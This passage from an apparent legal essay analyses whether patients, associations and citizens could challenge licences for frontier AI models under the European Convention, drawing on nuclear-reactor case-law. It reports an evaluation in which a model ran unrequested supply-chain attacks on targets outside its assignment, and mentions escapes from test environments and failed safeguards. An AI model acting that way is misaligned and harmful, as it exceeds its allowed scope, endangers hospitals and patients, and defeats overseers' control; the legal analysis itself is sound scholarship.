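Real evaluations have begun to produce this type of evidence, though not about named hospitals. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety framework. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tried a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software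 they already trust, in 29.2% of simulated runs. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

Findings like these make the danger specific because they describe what the model does and how. They also help an applicant show that the danger is imminent. A reactor's neighbour struggles to do this because the risk is the same on every day of the licence. With a frontier model, evaluators can show that something has changed from one model to the next. The licence also has a starting date, after which a criminal may be able to use a model that was previously available only to the developer and its testers.

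The government can reasonably answer that a success rate in a simulation is not the probability that somebody will attack this network, and that the evaluators deliberately removed the safeguards. OpenAI's "Critical" label likewise describes what a model can do, and the company restricted access to those capabilities when it released Astra. A reactor core without containment would also kill people living nearby, but this did not help the Swiss residents' case.

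Some invented figures show how far the evidence might take her. Suppose a hospital network has a 2% chance each year of an attack that interrupts treatment, and the licensed model raises this to 6%. Over two years, the chance of at least one such attack goes up from about 4% to about 11.6%. If an interruption would seriously injure one dialysis patient in a hundred, the licence adds this much to her own risk:

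(0.1164 − 0.0396) × 0.01 ≈ 0.00077, or about 1 in 1,300.

The Swiss guideline figure for a large early release from a reactor was about 1 in 100,000 over ten years. Her risk is over 75 times as high, and over two years rather than ten, but the harm is still far less likely than the "highly probable" harm that the Grand Chamber had in mind when it relaxed the imminence requirement for climate change. She will lose if the judges require a danger that is about to injure her.

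She is at least personally exposed. She depends on her network's machines to stay alive, and an official document singles out that network, much as the iodine tablets singled out the residents of zone 1. The network may have 200,000 other patients, but the case-law does not require an applicant to be the only person exposed.

If she asks the minister to refuse the licence, the government can say that attackers will use another model, and the benefit to her looks hypothetical. She would do better to demand a condition requiring the developer to give the hospital network early access and to delay the release until engineers have repaired the weaknesses the evaluators found. The Zanders made a similar request when they asked for drinking water. She would have the repairs, as they would have had the water, whether or not the feared harm happened.

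Her challenge could still fail if the statute does not allow such a condition, or if she has another way to get the repairs. If she could sue the hospital for running insecure software, the government would argue that the licence proceedings are not decisive. In *Zander*, nobody could order precautions beyond those in the permit, which made the link obvious.

On the present formula she would probably lose under Article 6. Her chance of winning is perhaps one in three if she asks for the licence to be refused, and closer to even if she asks for the repairs. These are rough judgments, because no applicant has yet combined an official finding about a named facility with a danger that depends on a criminal's decision. Her odds are better under Article 8. In the Milford Haven gas case, a safety regulator's description of what a gas escape could do to the town helped to bring the applicants within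 Article 8, and people affected by a decision about such a danger must be able to appeal to a court. An evaluation that names her hospital is similar evidence, though the Court would first have to extend this principle from environmental cases to software.

### The association and the safety file

The association has the easiest case, provided it complains about being denied information. Suppose the minister withheld half of the evaluation, and the association says it could not comment properly as a result. The outcome would decide whether it gets the documents. Under *Burestop 55*, the association should pass all four questions without having to show any danger.

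The government would probably argue that the law gives the association a role in an administrative procedure but no civil right. The French associations could already sue in a national court, whereas this law provides no court. That difference should not matter much, because the association's complaint is that it has no court to go to. Temelín is a more worrying precedent, because the Czech association's right to participate ended once the authorities decided that nature was not affected. An AI law that gave associations a role only in "high-risk" cases would create the same risk. With that caveat, the association is likely to succeed, with perhaps a 75% chance.

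It may win only a modest remedy. A judge could order the minister to disclose the file and consult again, and might annul the licence in the meantime, as a German court did at Mülheim-Kärlich because of procedural mistakes. But the minister could then license the model again on the same evidence. National security would also be a strong reason to keep parts of a cyber evaluation secret, since a description of how to hack a hospital would help attackers.

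If the association complains that the model is too dangerous, it would have much more difficulty. It would need the special rule for climate associations, which the Court refused to extend even to the toxic waste in Campania. It could avoid needing that rule if its members were the hospital network's patients. The Belgian landfill case shows that an association can rely on the position of members who live with the problem, so its claim would be about as strong as the dialysis patient's.

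American law also treats claims about procedure differently from claims about danger. Hunt relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases. The US District Court for the District of Hawaii replied that Congress had authorised such challenges by statute. Hunt had no procedural right of that kind. A person who has one, and uses it to protect a concrete interest, does not have to meet all the usual standards of immediacy or show as clearly that winning the case will help.

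Some associations have to show an injury of their own. On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits sued five AI companies in a California court. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they are suing mainly under the state's law against unfair business practices and want to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. The complaint cites the companies' own warnings and the recent escapes from test environments. According to Head Topics, the plaintiffs say the danger has forced them to divert resources from other work.

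That argument may succeed in California, where the state supreme court accepted diverted resources as an injury in a 2023 case against a health insurer. It would be weak in Strasbourg, because a group chooses to spend money opposing a model, and that expense does not make the model's safety a question about the group's own civil rights.

### Zones, inspectors and operating records

Most of what the Court said about Swiss reactors assumed facts about nuclear power that do not hold for AI. Some of these differences help the objectors, and others weaken their case.

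Radiation weakens with distance, so the authorities could draw a zone 1 around a reactor, and the people inside it had at least victim status. They cannot draw such a zone for software, because an attack can reach a hospital 5,000 km away as easily as one across the street. This is the main reason the citizen cannot distinguish herself from anybody else.

Lawmakers could base standing on dependence instead of distance. Governments already keep lists of hospitals, power companies and other operators whose failure would endanger the public, and a statute could give standing to people who rely on an operator named in an evaluation. This would work well for dialysis patients but badly for an electricity grid, because the whole country depends on it. It would not help someone who fears loss of control.

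Reactors also have inspectors. In *Athanassoglou* the Court considered the Swiss regulators and two international missions independent of the operator, and largely for that reason preferred their views to those of the residents' expert. AI evaluators rely much more on the companies they examine. No British law obliges a developer to submit a model to the AI Security Institute, so the Institute needs developers' cooperation to get access. OpenAI itself classified Astra as "Critical". In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times.

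A licensing law would improve on this, but the minister would probably still rely on tests that the developer had designed or run. The Court would then have much less reason to treat an official assurance as an answer to an objector's expert, and the *Athanassoglou* reasoning would lose its strongest support. The objector would still have to show a danger, and with fewer independent inspections she would have fewer official findings to cite. In *Tauira*, the gaps in the evidence counted against the applicants. Weak inspection would help the objector only if the Court also accepted that a state cannot use its own failure to investigate as a defence.

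Beznau II had been running for 23 years when the Federal Council licensed it in 1994, and engineers had records from many similar reactors. A frontier model has no such history on the day it gets its licence. Developers replace their leading models within months, so a model may no longer be a leading one by the time it has a useful record. The government therefore cannot say that the technology has been safe for decades, as Switzerland more or less could.

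The short record of recent agents includes the break-ins of 2026. A judge could treat these as precursors, the engineering term for minor failures that show how a major one might begin. The break-ins are more persuasive than the Beznau residents' comparison of designs, because safeguards failed in practice. The government would reply that each incident involved a particular model in a particular test, and that the developer has since changed its controls. There is too little experience for either side to show whether the new controls work. The rapid turnover also hurts the objectors because court cases are slow. The Beznau earthquake case took more than five years, so a judgment about a two-year AI licence would come long after the licence had expired.

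### When an equivalent model is available elsewhere

Closing the Mühleberg plant would have ended the danger it posed, but refusing a licence for one AI model may leave a state's residents almost exactly as exposed as before, because another company offers something similar or because attackers abroad can use the model anyway. Of the four differences, this one weakens the objectors' case most.

Hunt lost partly because he asked for an order against OpenAI alone. The US District Court for the District of Hawaii could not see how that would protect him while other companies went on offering comparable systems. The four Swiss women faced nearly the same objection in Strasbourg, because meeting the Swiss emissions target would not by itself have made any of them safer.

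The strength of the objection depends on the model and the danger. If the model is clearly more capable than any other, refusing the licence delays the danger until competitors catch up, and a hospital could use a six-month delay to repair its systems. If anybody can download an equally capable model for free, refusal achieves almost nothing. If the danger is a loss of control during training, the state where the training takes place can prevent that accident, even if it cannot prevent one in another country.

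The climate judgment contains a partial answer in its approach to causation, which Kapelańska-Pręgowska describes as novel. When the Court considered whether Switzerland had done enough under Article 8, it was enough that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, whether or not they would have prevented it. A state also could not excuse itself by pointing to other states' emissions. Without such a rule, every country could say that its own contribution made no difference, and no court could hold any of them responsible. Likewise, if each licensing state can defend its decision by pointing to the models that other states allow, nobody can contest any of the decisions.

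But the Court used this reasoning under Article 8 and did not apply it to the women's Article 6 claim. An objector to an AI licence would need the Court to extend it to Article 6, and *Benthem* gives her a small argument for doing so. The Dutch government said that Benthem, the garage owner, could do the same business elsewhere, but the Court still thought the link between the licence and his rights was direct. Developers therefore keep their right to a hearing even if other markets are open to them. An objector should arguably keep hers even if other models are on sale, although Benthem was certain to lose something and she is not.

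### Precaution and the right to life

A few scholars have applied human rights law to catastrophic AI risk. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, although nobody knows how large that risk is. Sancin, a professor of international law, introduces a collection from a Slovenian research project on what the right to life requires of states that develop or use AI. The Council of Europe's AI handbook, *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, applies general Convention principles to the technology, including the positive obligations that may require a state to pass and enforce laws.

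Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law that reaches beyond the environment. They distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks whose likelihood is unclear, and risks whose existence scientists dispute. They put human extinction from AI in the last group and think precaution applies even there. They also invoke the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats, and the Strasbourg court has held that states must regulate dangerous activities such as waste sites and reservoirs near people's homes. That duty extends to the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of the activity. If it covers frontier AI, a state that requires no licence may already be in breach.

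This is a serious argument about what states owe, but it does not settle who can go to court. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites the Mühleberg judgment in a footnote as an example of a restrictive approach to the right to life. That judgment was about access to a court, not the state's duty to protect life. The Court could therefore accept the paper's whole argument about precaution and still hold that the outcome of the licence proceedings is not decisive for the citizen.

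The precedents also give less support than they seem to for claims brought before any harm occurs. The leading waste-site case, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), followed a methane explosion that killed people living next to the tip, and the reservoir case followed a flood. The duty to regulate existed before those disasters, but the applicants enforced it only afterwards. The scholars also rely on *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The Committee found violations of other rights but not of the right to life, partly because there was still time to act.

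Critics of precaution in AI say that it gives up real benefits to avoid imaginary dangers. They draw on Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who argued that a strong precautionary principle paralyses decision-makers, because regulating and doing nothing both carry risks. Druzin and colleagues answer that Sunstein himself made an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate, where he thought a large margin of safety made sense. That is a fair reading, but his exception was meant for regulators choosing policy and doesn't address how easily a private person should be able to challenge that policy.

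The best case for loosening the Strasbourg test can be made without the precautionary principle. Convention rights are supposed to be practical and effective, as the Council of Europe handbook repeats, and a right to a hearing is neither if it begins only when a catastrophe is imminent. Someone whose well is polluted can sue afterwards, but after an irreversible loss of control there may be no functioning court, or nobody left to use it. The Swiss Supreme Court reasoned in 2014 that if the law obliges authorities to guard against improbable disasters, the people at risk must be able to enforce that duty before the disaster becomes probable. The developer can already go to court, so judges already have a role in AI licensing, and a hearing for objectors would let them hear the other side too.

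Article 6, however, protects a person whose own rights a decision determines. If a danger to everyone were enough, each of the nearly 700 million people in the Council of Europe's member states could challenge every licence in their country, and competitors could fund the lawsuits. The evidence would often consist of opinions about the future, on which experts disagree widely. Litigation could also delay for years a model that might have saved patients, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes that UNESCO encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect the right to life. A state that wants more scrutiny can provide it without Strasbourg. In the Dutch gas case, a health inspector, acting as a public official, fought for the neighbours' safety, and an AI law could give an independent inspector the right to take a minister to court.

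The objection about numbers rules out giving every worried citizen a hearing, but it does not count against hearing the patient. The Beznau residents would have met a test that required greater exposure than the public's and tenable evidence of a particular defect, instead of imminent danger. The patient would meet it too if an evaluation named her hospital. The test would still exclude most objectors, and judges would be assessing a document that the state's own experts had written.

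The citizen would still be excluded. She fears the worst outcome, but it would happen to everybody, so she cannot meet a requirement to be more exposed than other people, however low the Court sets the probability. Any court case about loss of control will therefore have to come from an association with rights of its own or from a public official.
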